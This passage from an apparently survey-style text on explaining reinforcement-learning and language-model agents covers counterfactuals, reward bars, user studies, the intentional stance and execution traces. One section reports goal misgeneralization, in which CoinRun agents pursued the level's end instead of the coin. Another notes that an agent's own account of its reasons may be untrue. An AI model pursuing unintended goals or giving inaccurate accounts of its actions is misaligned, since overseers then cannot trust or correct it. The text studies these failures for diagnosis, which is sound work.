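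Ideally the change should be as small as possible. If *f* is the classifier, *x* the original input and *y′* the desired output, one looks for the input *x′* that minimises

*λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)*

The first term measures how far the new output is from the desired one, and the second how far the new input is from the original. One repeats the search with larger values of *λ* until the output is close enough to *y′*. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

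*d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k*

where *MAD_k* measures how much feature *k* typically varies in the data. Changing a feature that varies a lot therefore counts for less. Adding up absolute differences also favours changing a few features and leaving the rest alone, which makes the result easier to read.

The choice of distance strongly affects which counterfactual the search finds. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year results from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, then searched for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the search produced earlier grade averages of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another, which are impossible. With the weighted distance, it produced reasonable exam scores, such as 34 instead of 39. It also changed the race of both Black students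 in the example to white, which shows that the network's prediction depended on race. A counterfactual that left race unchanged would not show that the prediction was independent of race, because a counterfactual describes only some of the things a decision depends on.

Wachter and colleagues treat the features as independent and do not model how one causally affects another. This is reasonable if someone wants to know what a classifier responds to or to check her file for mistakes, but less reasonable for giving advice, since a person who raises her income by changing jobs may also shorten her employment history.

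### What changes for agents

The first counterfactual methods for agents used this definition, treating the agent's state as the input and its action as the output. For the delivery robot, this gives a useful explanation: "With a grey floor, it would have taken the short corridor." But *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* argues that the definition needs to change, because two states can have similar features and still be many steps apart. A robot might have gone straight to its destination if it had stood one metre further left, but that spot may be behind a wall and take thirty steps to reach. In other cases, the agent cannot reach the similar state at all.

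Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore search for a sequence of actions *A* that leads from the current state *x* to a state where the agent would choose the desired action *a′*. They score each sequence on three measures, all of which should be low:

- Reachability is the number of actions in *A*.
- Fidelity is 1 minus the probability that the agent itself would choose those actions.
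- Stochastic certainty is 1 minus the probability that the agent will really choose *a′* once it has carried out *A*, given that chance events may intervene.

RACCER explores a tree of possible futures and picks the state with the lowest weighted sum of the three measures. Gajcin and Dusparic tested it on a small grid game in which an agent must shoot a dragon, but trees can grow back and block its line of fire. The agent chose the desired action in every counterfactual state RACCER produced, but in only 58% of those from an earlier method, which uses a neural network to alter the state directly. RACCER found no counterfactual in about a quarter of cases, mostly because a well-trained agent would never have taken the action in question.

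Reachability matters for advice about what to do next, but it can hinder diagnosis. The delivery robot can't repaint a floor, so a search through its own actions would never find a state where the red floor in front of it is grey. Yet the engineer needs that counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues' definition suits her purpose better, provided she chooses features that could vary in a real building.

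*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* also lists things other than the state that one can vary, including the agent's goal, its preferences among objectives, and unexpected events. A passenger may be puzzled when a self-driving taxi takes a detour, until she hears that it would have taken the direct route if it hadn't been on its way to pick up somebody else. What changes as a result may be a single action, a plan or a whole policy. For the delivery robot:

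- With a different state, such as a grey floor, it would have taken the short corridor.
- With a different action, the short corridor, its network predicted a return of −10. In the empty corridor the real return would have been −4.
- With a different objective, one in which safety counted less than two-thirds as much, it would have taken the short corridor.

The statement about the objective is easy to compute if the robot learned separate estimates for time and safety, because one can reweight them immediately. If it learned only their total, it needs retraining with the new reward. Reweighting is exact only if the new objective would not change the robot's later choices, because the estimates assume the choices it would make under the old objective.

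A semifactual explanation is the reverse of a counterfactual one. It states what could have been different without changing the result. For example, the explanation "Even if the corridor had been empty, the robot would have avoided it" would have revealed the fault while the robot was still in its old buildings.

To understand why a delivery was late, the owner needs to compare whole trips. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* describes a method by van der Waa and colleagues that runs the agent's policy and an alternative policy from the same state for a set number of steps, then reports the outcomes that only one of them reaches. For example, it might report that the robot got caught in a crowd on its actual route but would have avoided it by turning left at the third junction. The method needs a simulator or a good model of the building.

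### What people learn from these explanations

Madumal and colleagues tested their causal explanations on 120 people recruited online, with 30 in each of four groups. Participants watched clips of the StarCraft II agent and could ask "why?" or "why not?" about its actions. They then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0.

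| What participants received | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal explanations | 10.90 |
| Causal explanations with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Which variable the action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| No explanation | 8.53 |

The group given ordinary causal explanations did significantly better than the group given none (*p* = 0.006) and the group told only about relevant variables (*p* = 0.034). The group given the more detailed version did not do significantly better than either. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the two weakest groups had learned very little. When Madumal and colleagues gave no points for "I don't know", the means hardly changed. Scored that way, the best group predicted about 5.5 of the 8 actions correctly, a modest gain over the group without explanations, which predicted about 4.2. The explanations did not significantly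 increase trust in the agent.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared reward decomposition with saliency maps. The 124 participants, most of them students with no training in AI, watched an agent play a simple war game in which it had to attack one of four areas at each of 14 decision points. One group saw a bar for each kind of reward, another saliency maps, a third both and a fourth neither. Before each move, participants predicted what the agent would attack. At the end, they described how it made decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions.

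Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither (*p* = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, reward bars had a significant effect (*p* = 0.012), while the effect of saliency maps was weaker (*p* = 0.086). The bars and maps also helped people notice different things. Most people who mentioned that the agent was trying to maximise its score had seen the bars, and most who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die had seen the maps.

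The reward bars also revealed a fault in the agent, which predicted heavy penalties for damaging its own side even when it attacked enemies, although it almost never attacked its own side. Anderson and colleagues traced this "paranoia" to the learning algorithm SARSA, because the agent had sometimes attacked its own side at random while exploring. The eight participants who noticed the problem had all seen the reward bars.

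No group got better at predicting the agent's next move over the session, and which explanation helped depended on the situation. At one decision point, everyone who had seen only the reward bars was wrong, apparently because they didn't realise how much the agent's own health mattered. At three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. People with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Describing an agent well and predicting its next move are evidently different skills, and more information can help with one while hurting the other.

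Later experiments on the same question tested other explanations on other tasks, so they don't replicate these two studies. Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with the earlier counterfactual method on 121 people. Those who had seen RACCER's counterfactuals predicted 76.2% of the agent's actions correctly, against 70.9% for the others, a small but significant difference. The participants also saw two agents, one thrifty and one hasty, and chose which to use to keep costs down and which to use to finish quickly. They were right 53.2% of the time with RACCER and 58.6% with the other method, compared with 50% for guessing. People could thus predict many of an agent's moves without grasping its priorities, which reward bars display directly.

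Other results are also mixed. *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that people rated semifactuals designed for agents no higher than those from a method not designed for agents, perhaps because the test task was too simple. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), which concerns teams of agents, found that people were better at predicting what would happen when explanations covered how the agents' tasks depended on one another than when they covered each agent separately. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combined reward bars with selected scenes of the agent's behaviour and found significant benefits from both. But it trained its agents with HRA, whose estimates can misdescribe what the agent will do. The researchers checked that HRA learned about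 as well as ordinary training, but this does not show whether each bar was correct.

The design of the tests also limits the conclusions they support. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), 29 participants predicted an agent's moves first without explanations and then with them, so any improvement could come partly from practice. Most studies ask participants to predict only the next action. *CausalXRL* (2026) and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) test something closer to what the owner of a late robot wants to know. The first has participants choose among eight possible plans in a strategy game, and the second has them identify what made an agent fail.

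### Did the estimates cause the action?

In the new building, the delivery robot's reward bars would still show −4 for time and +6 for safety, as they did in the old ones. But the short corridor is empty, so the detour adds no safety and loses 4 points. The bars accurately show the network's predictions, but its safety prediction is wrong.

The robot's log will not show the mistake, because the robot never enters a short corridor with a red floor. To find it, an engineer has to send the robot through one and compare the result with the estimate. Juozapaitis and colleagues similarly point out that an agent in training has to try the actions it rejects often enough to learn accurate values for them, because explanations need those values.

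A wrong estimate can still be the true cause of an action. Whether it is depends on how the agent chooses, and Woodward's kind of experiment can settle the matter. Suppose the engineer reaches into the software at a red floor and raises the short corridor's safety estimate from −6 to −3, which would bring its total to −7:

| How the robot chooses | What it does after the change |
|---|---|
| It adds up separate estimates for time and safety | Takes the short corridor, since −7 beats −8 |
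| It uses a single Q-value, and somebody estimated the parts afterwards | Takes the long corridor as before |
| A separate network chooses, and Q-values only helped to train it | Takes the long corridor as before |

The agents that Juozapaitis and Anderson studied belong in the top row. Their reward bars show the numbers that produced the action, so the bars are faithful about its immediate cause even when the predictions are wrong. In the middle row, the parts are a surrogate and could divide the total in a way unrelated to how the network computed it.

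The bottom row covers the large family of actor-critic methods. One network, the actor, chooses actions. Another, the critic, estimates the expected return, and its estimates are used to train the actor. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* splits these estimates by kind of reward to help designers find out why training goes wrong. This use is sound because the estimates shaped the actor. They explain how training produced the policy, but the actor doesn't use them when it chooses an action.

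The two networks may even respond to different features. Suppose the robot's actor responds to the colour of the floor, while its critic responds to the number of people. At a crowded red corridor, the critic's bars would show 6 points of safety outweighing 4 points of time. They would justify the robot's turn well, even though the red floor had caused it. At an empty red corridor, the actor would still take the long route, even though the critic would rate it at −8 and the short one at −4.

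Even faithful reward bars don't show which part of the input produced them, so an owner may still think the robot was avoiding people. Anderson and colleagues made a separate saliency map for each bar, and for this robot, the safety bar's map would highlight the floor. Milani and colleagues suggest also showing which training experiences shaped each estimate, since people can't do much with reward bars alone. The engineer would then find that every collision that shaped the robot's safety estimate had happened in a corridor with a red floor.

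## Explaining behaviour by goals and beliefs

Someone who watches the delivery robot turn away from a crowded corridor will probably say that it wanted to avoid a collision and saw people in the way, rather than refer to its Q-values. People often explain each other's actions this way, and many researchers want agents to give the same kind of explanation.

### How people explain intentional action

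The psychologist Bertram Malle found that people explain unintentional behaviour, such as a sneeze, by citing a cause, but usually explain intentional actions by giving reasons. Reasons are the beliefs and desires the person acted on ("She took the bus because she wanted to get home early and thought the trains were on strike"), and are roughly what philosophers call motivating reasons. Sometimes people instead explain an intentional action by describing the background of those reasons ("She grew up in a town without trains") or what made the action possible ("The driver waited for her").

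All three kinds of answer can be given for the robot's detour. "It wanted to avoid a collision and thought the corridor was crowded" gives a reason, and is the only one of the three that attributes beliefs and desires to the robot. "It had many collisions in training" gives the background, and "the door to the long corridor was open" identifies what made the detour possible.

De Graaf and Malle argue that people expect the same kind of explanation from machines as from each other. If so, they will want reasons from robots too. One branch of XAI, called goal-driven XAI or explainable agency, builds robots and other agents that can tell lay users the reasons for their actions. Data-driven XAI instead explains what a trained model did with its input, for example with saliency maps or Shapley values.

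### Stored goals and learned policies

Giving reasons is straightforward if programmers have written the beliefs and goals into the software. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents work this way. A BDI version of the delivery robot might store three records:

- Belief: the short corridor is crowded.
- Goal: deliver the parcel without hitting anyone.
- Plan: if the short corridor is crowded, take the long one.

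The robot's program looks for a plan that fits its current beliefs and goals. To explain a turn, it prints the records of the beliefs and goals it used. An engineer can check that the explanation is faithful by deleting the belief that a person is in the short corridor and seeing whether the robot then goes that way. The belief explains the turn even if it is false, perhaps because the camera mistook a coat stand for a person.

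A learned policy can work without records of goals or beliefs. The delivery robot's network outputs only two estimates. The collision penalty was part of the training program, and the network never received it as an input. Training may or may not produce something inside a network that works like a belief or a goal. A language model can also describe its aims, but the description may be inaccurate.

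### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett denied that a system needs stored records of this kind to have beliefs and goals. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do, which Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, applies to AI:

- From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the thing's physical makeup. This works for everything in principle but is seldom practical.
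- From the design stance, we use what the parts are for. Anyone who wants to know what a chainsaw will do is better off with a diagram of its moving parts than with physics.
- From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, and work out what it ought to do given its beliefs and desires.

Dennett's favourite example was a chess computer. Its opponent can't follow the electrons or the millions of lines of code, but she can list the legal moves, rank them by how well they serve the aim of winning, and expect the computer to play one of the top few. Dennett called anything we can usefully predict this way an intentional system. He applied the term to clams and thermostats as well as people.

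Zerilli uses it to defend XAI methods against critics such as Rudin, who object that post-hoc explanations misrepresent how a model works. He is concerned with people who need to judge whether a decision about them was justified, such as a prisoner seeking parole. Together, Dennett and Zerilli supply the following case for describing learned systems by beliefs and goals:

1. If treating a system as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well, and with much less effort than studying its workings, we may say that it has the beliefs and goals in question.
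2. Large learned systems are predictable in this way, and their workings are too complicated to follow.
3. When people make decisions, we normally accept an account of their beliefs and aims as enough to judge those decisions. If a council bans tall buildings, residents want to hear that it wished to protect the area's recreational facilities. They don't ask for scans of the councillors' brains.
4. Human brains are as hard to follow as neural networks, so a machine that takes over a human's job should have to meet the same standard, unless there is a specific reason for a different one.
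5. Such an account is short enough to understand. It also lets people predict further decisions, which tests whether the factors it cites were really at work.
6. So an account of beliefs and goals that matches the system's behaviour is often enough for judging a decision, even if it is incomplete and idealised.

Zerilli gives the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Described in terms of beliefs, it classified a picture as a wolf because it believed that snow indicates a wolf. Anyone can see that this is a bad reason, since snow is not a property of wolves, and can reject the classification without knowing more about the network.

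The argument is about systems trained on labelled examples, whose goals Zerilli admits are rather trivial. A network that rates prisoners has the goal of assigning risk scores, so its beliefs explain nearly all of its behaviour. Goals matter much more for agents, because two robots with the same beliefs about a building will take different routes if one prioritises speed and the other safety. Zerilli also thinks we can safely assume that a machine has no ulterior motives and simply acts on its beliefs. This assumption is riskier for an agent, because its behaviour may serve a different goal from the one its designers intended.

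Zerilli accepts that people need to know more about a system's design if the account doesn't predict reliably, if the system has malfunctioned, or if it relies on a correlation nobody can interpret. One system found that patients with asthma recovered better from pneumonia. This is probably because doctors treat them more aggressively, but a reviewer who didn't know that couldn't interpret the finding. The delivery robot's engineer is dealing with a malfunction, so Zerilli would agree that she needs more than a description of its goals.

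### Does predicting an action explain it?

Like the decision tree that tests for people, the explanation "It wants to avoid people" correctly predicted every turn the robot made in its old buildings but was wrong about the cause.

Zerilli agrees that prediction alone is not enough, since someone could simulate an agent, predict everything it does and be no closer to understanding why. He thinks explaining the behaviour by beliefs and goals supplies the missing meaning. This doesn't answer the objection, because the false account of the robot also uses beliefs and goals.

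A better reply, from premise 5, is that if the cited factors really influenced the system's behaviour, they should let us predict what it will do with new inputs. The explanation "It wants to avoid people" fails this test in the new building, where the robot avoids an empty corridor. The reply works only if somebody tests the account in situations where rival accounts predict different actions.

Zerilli sometimes accepts a somewhat misleading explanation, provided it predicts a model's outputs accurately. If a risk model depended on race only through age and criminal history, as Rudin suspects of COMPAS, he thinks an accurate explanation of this kind that cited race would still be valuable. It would help someone studying how the scores differ between groups, but it would direct a prisoner who wanted to correct a mistake in his file to the wrong information.

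Dennett would add that beliefs and goals are patterns in behaviour, so it is a mistake to search the network for a part that contains a goal. This is a good answer to the objection that no such part exists. But "avoids people" and "avoids red floors" are different patterns, and someone still has to find out which one the robot's behaviour follows.

### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates a real case of this kind in the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The agent became good at reaching it, and anyone watching would have said it wanted the coin.

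When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent still navigated the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization. The agent's skills carried over to the new levels, but its behaviour served a different goal from the intended one.

An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident, so success rates can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on preventing this failure, an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

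"It wants to reach the end of the level" is still ambiguous, because the agent might have been trying to move right or trying to reach the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

The agent was an actor-critic system, and its critic's estimates suggested a different goal. They were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin there made no discernible difference to them. An observer relying on them would have concluded that the agent was heading for the wall. This real system thus resembles the imagined delivery robot, whose actor and critic also respond to different features.

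The same researchers trained other agents whose goals were unclear in other ways:

- One learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Offered a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Its training had never settled whether colour or shape mattered.
- Another earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training. When they were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chests, although it needed only half. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to get the keys shown in the corner of the screen, which it already had.

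More varied training often helps. Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that agents could find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level. But an agent trained to find cheese in one corner of a maze kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

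### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. A reward function *R* fits the policy *π* if no other action would ever have been better:

*Q_R(s, π(s)) ≥ Q_R(s, a) for every state s and action a*

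*Q_R* stands for the Q-values calculated with that reward. Many reward functions meet this condition. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes that a reward of zero everywhere always meets it, because every action is then equally good. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number also does not change which actions are best.

In the delivery robot's old buildings, short corridors were either red and crowded or grey and empty. At least four reward functions fit every turn it made there:

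| Reward function | Red and crowded: short, long | Grey and empty: short, long |
|---|---|---|
| −1 per step, −20 per collision | −10, −8 | −4, −8 |
| −2 per step, −40 per collision | −20, −16 | −8, −16 |
| −1 per step, −5 for entering a red corridor | −9, −8 | −4, −8 |
| Always zero | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The difference between the first two rows is harmless because both lead to the same choices everywhere. The third row is a problem because it leaves people out entirely but fits the robot's record in the old buildings as well as the true reward does.

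Ng and Russell choose among the rewards that fit the observed actions by preferring those that make these actions clearly better than the alternatives, and simple rewards over complicated ones. This rules out the zero reward, but a simple reward that clearly favours the observed actions can still be the wrong one.

More observations of the same kind don't help either. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. But some agents are rewarded for keeping their choices somewhat random, so their action probabilities reveal how strongly they favour each option. Cao and colleagues found that observers can resolve the ambiguity for these agents by watching them pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors.

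### Does the robot avoid people or red floors?

The engineer can apply the same idea by separating the two things that always went together. She needs one short corridor with a red floor and nobody in it, and another with a grey floor and a crowd:

| What the robot avoids | Red floor, nobody there | Grey floor, crowd |
|---|---|---|
| People | Short | Long |
| Red floors | Long | Short |
| Either one | Long | Long |
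| Only the two together | Short | Short |

She needs both trials. The detour in the new building rules out "people" but is also what a robot would do if it avoided both people and red floors. When she puts a grey mat over a red floor in a crowded corridor, the robot drives into the crowd, which leaves only "red floors". (She should use crash-test dummies.)

Even this doesn't determine the robot's goal, because different combinations of goals and beliefs can predict the same behaviour. Suppose one observer says the robot dislikes red floors, and another says it wants to avoid collisions and believes every red corridor is crowded. The two explanations predict the same turns in all four kinds of corridor.

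The two descriptions imply different results if the robot can learn from experience. If the engineer switches its training back on and sends it through the empty red corridor, each smooth trip raises its estimate by a tenth of the remaining distance to −4. After four trips the estimate has risen from −10 to about −7.9, and the robot starts choosing the short corridor by itself. That looks more like correcting a false belief than overcoming a dislike. But the robot will now enter crowded red corridors too, since it still can't tell them from empty ones. With training switched off, as in normal use, nothing distinguishes the two descriptions.

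One can also doubt that the robot has a goal at all. It might just have a habit of turning when it sees red. Langosco and colleagues tested for this difference in a simple grid world, using a method that compares two ways of predicting a trajectory *τ*:

*p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)*

*p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)*

The first formula averages over possible goals *R*, and the second over fixed rules of behaviour *d*. The weights *η* represent how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. If the first probability is higher, the trajectory looks like the pursuit of some goal. In the test, a policy that kept going to its target's old location received a probability of more than 99.9% of being an agent. A policy that got stuck as soon as its starting point changed received only 6.7%.

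This is close to a numerical version of Dennett's criterion, and it shows that an agent with the wrong goal still has a goal. But Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that sensible weights for the possible goals are hard to choose.

### Summaries of selected moments

Tests like these require the user to already suspect something about how the agent behaves. A person who has just bought a delivery robot may not have a suspicion, and she can't watch hundreds of hours of deliveries to form one. Policy summaries show her a small selection of the robot's behaviour. Of the 29 works on summaries that Saulières counts, 13 show short sequences of behaviour and 8 show single critical states.

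The best-known method comes from Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*. It rates the importance of a state by how much the agent stands to lose there by acting badly:

*I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)*

VIPER weights states by the same difference, so the importance is again 2 at the robot's junction and 100 at the top of the staircase. In the experiments, HIGHLIGHTS worked as follows:

1. Run the agent 50 times and calculate the importance of each state it reaches.
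2. Keep the five most important states, replacing the least important one whenever a better candidate turns up. Leave a gap of at least 50 states between candidates so that the clips don't overlap.
3. Show each one as a clip of 40 states, including 10 that came afterwards.

The five clips may look alike, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two.

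Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training, which scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched summaries of two agents and chose one to play on their behalf. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were misleading, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early on. In a second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped more than HIGHLIGHTS with the hardest comparison, which was between the two weaker agents.

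People's confidence did not reliably follow their accuracy. In one comparison they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary don't realise what it has left out.

What it leaves out depends on the importance formula. Amir and Amir note that the formula makes little sense when there are many possible actions, because the agent would never consider the worst one. If the robot could also drive into a glass door at the junction, losing 50 points, the junction's importance would rise from 2 to 42, even though the choice between the corridors would be the same. *I Don't Think So* (2021), a paper on comparing agents, describes a variant that subtracts the second-best Q-value instead of the worst, which would keep the junction's importance at 2.

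The formula also relies on the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong. In the empty red corridor, the robot's estimates give an importance of 2, but the real returns are −4 and −8, a difference of 4. With either value, the staircase would replace the junction in the summary. And if the summary did include a clip from one of the old buildings, the owner would see a robot sensibly avoiding a crowd.

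A summary can also be text. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) ran agents in small grid worlds for 50 episodes each, used a program to describe every observation and action in words, and had a language model summarise the descriptions. Six researchers watched videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. The language model's summaries covered about 81% of the researchers' points, and the researchers accepted about 82% of the language model's points, counting partial matches as half.

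In a study with 192 people, 75.5% thought a language model's written description of an agent was better than a HIGHLIGHTS video for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. Participants were not significantly better at picking out the right agent from three videos when they used the text. Some said the text explained why an agent acted as it did, but the language model could only guess at this because it had received a record of what the agent observed, did and earned, and nothing from inside the agent's network. For example, it wrote that an agent avoided lava, "demonstrating awareness of environmental hazards", but the awareness was its interpretation of the avoidance in the record.

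### Can people identify an agent's goal?

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help people work out an agent's goal. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. One earned points for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it stayed alive, so its goal was to die as soon as possible.

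The 100 participants saw a situation from the game with an explanation of the agent's decision, chose one of the four goals and said how confident they were. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. Guessing would give 25% correct answers. The last column combines the answers that people marked "confident" or "very confident":

| What the explanation showed | Correct | Correct when confident |
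|---|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 57% |
| The rewards it expected over the next 40 steps, in words and a chart | 34.9% | 37% |
| Its next action, in words | 28.7% | 28% |
| A saliency map for its next action | 22.5% | 24% |

Only the video beat guessing for all four goals. Even with the video, people often mistook the agent that ate dots for the one that ate pills and ghosts. The reward forecasts worked well for one goal, dying quickly, which people identified half the time. Only this agent had negative forecasts, so people could recognise it by the minus sign. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that people assumed the features important to the network were the ones they would consider important themselves.

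More than half of the 1,600 answers were confident, but only about 38% of those were correct, compared with 31% of the rest. For the videos, accuracy rose from 38% among unconfident answers to 57% among confident ones. Confidence was misleading for the descriptions of the next action, where people who were very confident were right 21% of the time.

Participants' ratings were also a poor guide to how well they understood the agent's goal. They said the descriptions of the next action helped them understand it almost as much as the videos did (3.50 against 3.56 out of 5), although they were right about half as often with the descriptions. They gave the reward forecasts the lowest ratings, even though these led to the second-highest accuracy. Developers who choose an explanation method by asking users whether it helped them understand the agent could easily choose a bad one.

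Some of the poor results may be due to the study itself. Towers and colleagues report that several participants found the task or the explanations confusing, that they asked only four questions per method, and that they did not check whether participants were still paying attention. The agents also sometimes played badly, which makes any goal harder to recognise. The video's lead is unsurprising because it showed several moves, while the other explanations of behaviour covered only one.

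The task was easier than real life in one respect, because the right answer was always on a list of four. The owner of the delivery robot has no list, and if she wrote one, it would probably include avoiding people and saving time but not avoiding red floors. The right answer was also defined as the reward used in training, so someone who watched the CoinRun agent run past the coin and answered "it wants the coin" would count as correct. This definition probably mattered little in Ms. Pac-Man, where the agents played the same game they had trained on.

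## Language-model agents: execution records and the agent's own account

The delivery robot's network outputs only two estimates, so its owner has to experiment to find out what the network responds to. An agent built on a language model writes text as it works, and its owner can also ask it why it did something. The text is easy to read but may not be true.

### What such an agent leaves behind

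A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* describes an agent as a system that uses such a model to interpret its situation and choose actions. The rest of the system supplies memory, tools such as web search, and a loop that feeds the result of each action back to the model. A coding agent, for example, can search a whole project, edit several files, run the program and adapt to the results.

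Suppose the owner of the delivery robot replaces its controller with an agent of this kind. In the new building, the log at the junction might contain five entries:

1. The agent requests a map, which lists a route of 4 steps and another of 8.
2. It requests a camera report on the short corridor, which reads "red floor, 0 people".
3. It writes: "The short corridor is probably busy, so the long one is safer."
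4. It sends the robot into the long corridor, and the robot arrives after 8 steps.
5. The owner asks why it went that way, and it answers: "To avoid people."

The whole log is the execution trace. Software outside the model records the tool calls and their results, so the trace is good evidence of what the agent did and what information it received. Entry 3 is the agent's chain of thought, and entry 5 is a self-report. The trace shows that the model wrote these sentences, but not that they are true, so they are candidate explanations that still need testing.

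Real traces can be too long to read. Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, point out that ChatGPT's agent mode shows users so many steps that they may lose interest in checking them. They recommend labelling each step with its role, showing users the plan before the agent starts, and stating where the agent relied on assumptions. If several agents work together, users also need to know whether the agents reached their conclusions independently. Otherwise, users may take agreement as confirmation even if all the agents made the same assumption.

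### Looking for faults in traces

Chaduvula and colleagues used traces to study why agents fail. One agent, built on OpenAI's o4-mini, attempted 50 customer-service tasks from the TAU-bench Airline benchmark, such as rebooking or cancelling a flight. Another, built on GPT-4.1, attempted 33 web-based tasks from AssistantBench. The researchers then had GPT-5 check each trace for six kinds of fault, without telling it whether the run had succeeded. One such fault is inconsistent state tracking, in which the agent loses track of the situation, for instance by relying on a restriction that no longer applies.

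The results for the airline tasks were:

| Fault | Failed runs with it | Successful runs with it | Success rate with it | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent state tracking | 52.6% | 19.4% | 37.5% | 73.5% |
| Actions that don't fit the goal | 63.2% | 41.9% | 52.0% | 72.0% |
| Departure from the plan | 21.1% | 12.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Poor recovery from errors | 68.4% | 67.7% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
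| Wrong choice of tool | 26.3% | 29.0% | 64.3% | 61.1% |
| Incorrect use of a tool | 31.6% | 45.2% | 70.0% | 56.7% |

These percentages don't match the 28 successes and 22 failures that Chaduvula and colleagues report. No whole number of runs out of 22 gives 52.6%. The percentages do fit 31 successes and 19 failures, which would mean that state tracking went wrong in 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones. By Fisher's exact test, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Since there were six kinds of fault to compare, this is suggestive but not strong evidence.

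The evidence from AssistantBench is weaker still. GPT-5 found a wrong choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failed runs and in neither of the 2 successful ones, and Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that this fault prevents success. But if the 15 faults had been distributed at random among the 33 runs, there would have been a 29% chance that neither successful run had one.

Chaduvula and colleagues also write that inconsistent state tracking reduces the probability of success by 49%. The success rate was about half as high in runs with this fault, but a difficult task could cause both the fault and the failure. They acknowledge that their method mainly identifies correlations. One could test whether the fault causes failure by correcting the agent's mistaken information in the middle of a run and seeing whether it then succeeds more often. The difference between correlation and cause matters in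 the last row of the table, where agents that used a tool incorrectly succeeded more often than those that didn't. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that these agents were attempting more complicated operations.

They also tested SHAP, the attribution method based on Shapley values. They reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no entries, one for each kind of fault, and trained a simple statistical model to predict from them whether the run succeeded. SHAP gave the highest scores to actions that didn't fit the goal (0.473), faulty state tracking (0.422) and incorrect use of tools (0.415). Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution can identify which faults are generally associated with failure but can't reliably show what went wrong in a particular run.

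However, SHAP explained the model that predicted outcomes, not the agent. The six entries also omitted the order of events, so no method could have used them to find the step where a run went wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't show that attribution fails on agents. A better test would apply attribution to the agent's own choices. For instance, researchers could remove one tool result from the text the model reads, run that step again, and check whether the agent still cancels the same flight.

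### Comparing what an agent assumes with its evidence

Traces can also be the basis of explanations for ordinary users. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, produce such explanations in four stages:

1. A language model splits the user's goal into requirements that can be checked separately. One requirement for the robot might be to make sure that the short corridor is clear before using it.
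2. For each step, the language model proposes which requirements the agent's next action treats as settled, and which ones the trace contains evidence for. It must point to a specific entry in the trace each time.
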